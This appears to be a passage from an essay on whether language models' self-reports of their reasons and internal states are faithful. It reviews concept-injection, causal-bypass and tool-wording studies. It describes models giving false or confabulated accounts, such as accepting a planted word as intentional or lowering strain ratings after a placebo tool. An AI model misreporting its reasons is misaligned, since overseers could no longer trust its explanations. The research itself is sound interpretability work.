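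Even excellent self-prediction would give us little evidence about a model's reasons. The order model could predict perfectly that it would choose A and still wrongly report safety as the reason.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey changed a model's internal state directly. To get a representation of "dust", for example, he recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, added the difference to its activations, and asked if it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought and identify the right one. It had to report the detection before writing the word, because otherwise it might have inferred the answer from its own text.

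Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in only about 20% of trials at the best setting, but it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injected one. The injection wasn't just making the model more agreeable, because it didn't answer "yes" more often when Lindsey injected the same activations while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

The model may also have claimed to detect a thought only because the injection inclined it to talk about dust and the claim was the easiest way to do so. In another version, he therefore told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still detected the injected concept in 18% of 50 trials.

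Some failures were strange. After an injection of "ocean", the model reported detecting nothing but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Successful reports also included descriptions of how the thought felt, which Lindsey says may be made up.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found some internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and others that influence where it says the intervention occurred. This strengthens the case that the reports depend on the states the intervention altered.

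Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to reason-giving. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. When he asked about the word in the next turn, the model called it an accident. But if he also injected the representation of "bread" into the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

So the model's answer depended on an earlier internal state, which is much better than inventing an intention from the text alone. But the answer was false, because Lindsey had written "bread" himself and the injected state hadn't produced the word. The model seems to have treated a match between a state and an output as evidence that the state led to the output. That inference is usually reasonable, but it would fail for the order model, whose belief that A is safer matches its choice but didn't cause it.

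### Correct reports that bypass the state

A report can also be right without depending on the state. Tang, Kim and colleagues call this *causal bypass* in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026). Suppose a model's safety state is strong whenever the safety row is "high". We train the model to report whether safety influenced its choice, and it learns to base its reports on the row. Those reports may be accurate on every ordinary prompt. But if we weaken the state without changing the row, the model will start choosing B and still report that safety influenced its choice. The second row of the first table in this section shows this case. The same thing may have happened when models learned to report the preferences that researchers had instilled in them.

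Tang and colleagues studied simpler reports, in which a model states how active one of its neurons is. They first trained models by showing them text and rewarding reports that matched the neuron's activity. The models did well on new text, but when the researchers replaced the neuron's activity with another value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. For example, if a neuron is active mostly on French text, a model could report high activity just because it is reading French.

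To address this, they also made such replacements during part of the training, setting the neuron to a random value and rewarding the model for reporting that value. The model could no longer infer the answer from the text, so it had to read the neuron somehow. Its reports then matched the replaced values much better, remained as accurate on natural values, and generalized better to unfamiliar material such as Bengali text.

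Tang and colleagues insist on testing both natural and replaced values because a model can also fail in the opposite way, by noticing that something has disturbed its network while being unable to read its ordinary states. They think many injection experiments leave this possibility open. A model might detect an injected thought about dust because it is an anomaly, yet be unable to detect an ordinary belief, such as the belief that A is safer, formed by reading a table.

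Extending their method from neurons to reasons would take a lot of work. The trained models could report on neurons at new positions in a text, but not on neurons or layers left out of training. A belief about safety may also involve many neurons, each of which does other things. The researchers would also have to decide which reports to reward. The correct report for a neuron is a number, but to judge a reported reason, they would need to know what the state they were changing was about.

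### Reports that follow the wording

An experimenter can also change a report without deliberately changing the state or the facts. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four leading models of late 2025 submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. With every action, the models also had to rate how unpleasant their current state was, from 1 to 7.

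In some runs, the models also had a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state" and as useful when they noticed strain. The tool only returned a message. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. In other runs, the same models had a tool that checked the system's status, and it had much less effect. With Claude Opus 4.5, the average drop was 1.48 points for the reset tool and zero for the status tool.

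The description invited models to use the reset tool when they felt strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and about to fall anyway. That could explain part of the drop. But ratings also rose less over whole sessions with the reset tool than with the status tool, which this explanation doesn't predict.

Szeider held the task fixed but not the network, so his data can't separate the two explanations he offers. The models may have written what suited the story without any relevant internal change, or the description may have changed their internal state and they reported that change accurately. He compares the second possibility to a sugar pill, which can reduce a patient's pain because she expects it to.

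The choice between these explanations depends partly on what the ratings are about. A falling rating is misleading if it concerns progress on the task, since there was none. It might be accurate if it concerns some strain inside the model. In a further version, Szeider told the models to rate only their progress and to ignore any talk of strain. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings after using the tool. For those two the comparison with a sugar pill is less of an excuse, because a model that had followed the instruction would have had nothing to report. (Opus never used the tool in this version, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to tell.)

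Researchers could try to separate the explanations by finding an internal state that predicts the ratings before the tool appears, then checking whether the description changes that state. If the ratings fell but the state didn't, the reports would probably reflect the description rather than that state. For the drugs, we could similarly present the same two profiles as part of a "patient safety review" or a "cost review" and see whether the stated reason changes while the choice and the states that drive it stay the same.

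### What to call the state

Suppose researchers run a sound experiment and find a direction in a model's activations that is strong when A has the better safety record. Turning it down makes the model choose A less often. It also makes the model stop citing safety, even when the researchers fill in "A" as its answer. These results rule out bypass. The researchers would naturally call this the safety direction and conclude that the model told the truth when it cited safety.

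In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized this sort of name. Quanta Magazine quotes his advice that a programmer who has called the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether he can still persuade anyone that it understands something. If we call our direction G0034, the experiment has shown that it affects both the choice of A and the word "safety", but not that it is about harm to patients. If the table was accurate in every prompt, a state about the entry in the safety row would have produced the same results.

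Cox and colleagues face a version of this problem with their probe. They consider whether its direction means something like "my answer is no" or "this is implausible", and prefer the latter, partly because the words most closely associated with the direction include "impossible". "This is implausible" could be the model's reason for answering no, whereas "my answer is no" could only be its decision. Steering would change the answer on either interpretation. They could test this further by also asking whether each sentence is *im*plausible. The direction should then favour "yes" only if it represents implausibility.

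Lindsey labels the activations he injects by the prompt they came from. If the prompt was about dust, he counts the model's report as accurate if it mentions dust. When he injected random activations instead, the model detected something in 9 of 100 trials and named concepts with no discernible pattern. No one could check those names because no one knew what, if anything, the activations represented. Without knowing what a state represents, we can test whether a report depends on it, but not whether the report is accurate.

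Interventions can still help researchers choose between names if they also vary the prompts. They could tell the model that the safety row is about bottles and describe the actual harms in a separate paragraph. If G0034 now changes with the paragraph, and turning it down still changes both the choice and the reason, then it isn't just about the row. If G0034 still changes with the row, the model's "because it is safer" depends on the state that drove its choice, but the doctor is wrong about what that state represents.

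More interventions won't help decide between rival interpretations that no available prompt can separate. Researchers could know exactly how G0034 affects every answer and still disagree about what it represents. Someone who thinks content depends on selected function would ask why training preserved G0034. Williams would ask which interpretation makes the model most reasonable, and Pitt would ask whether the model has any experience of thinking that A is safer.
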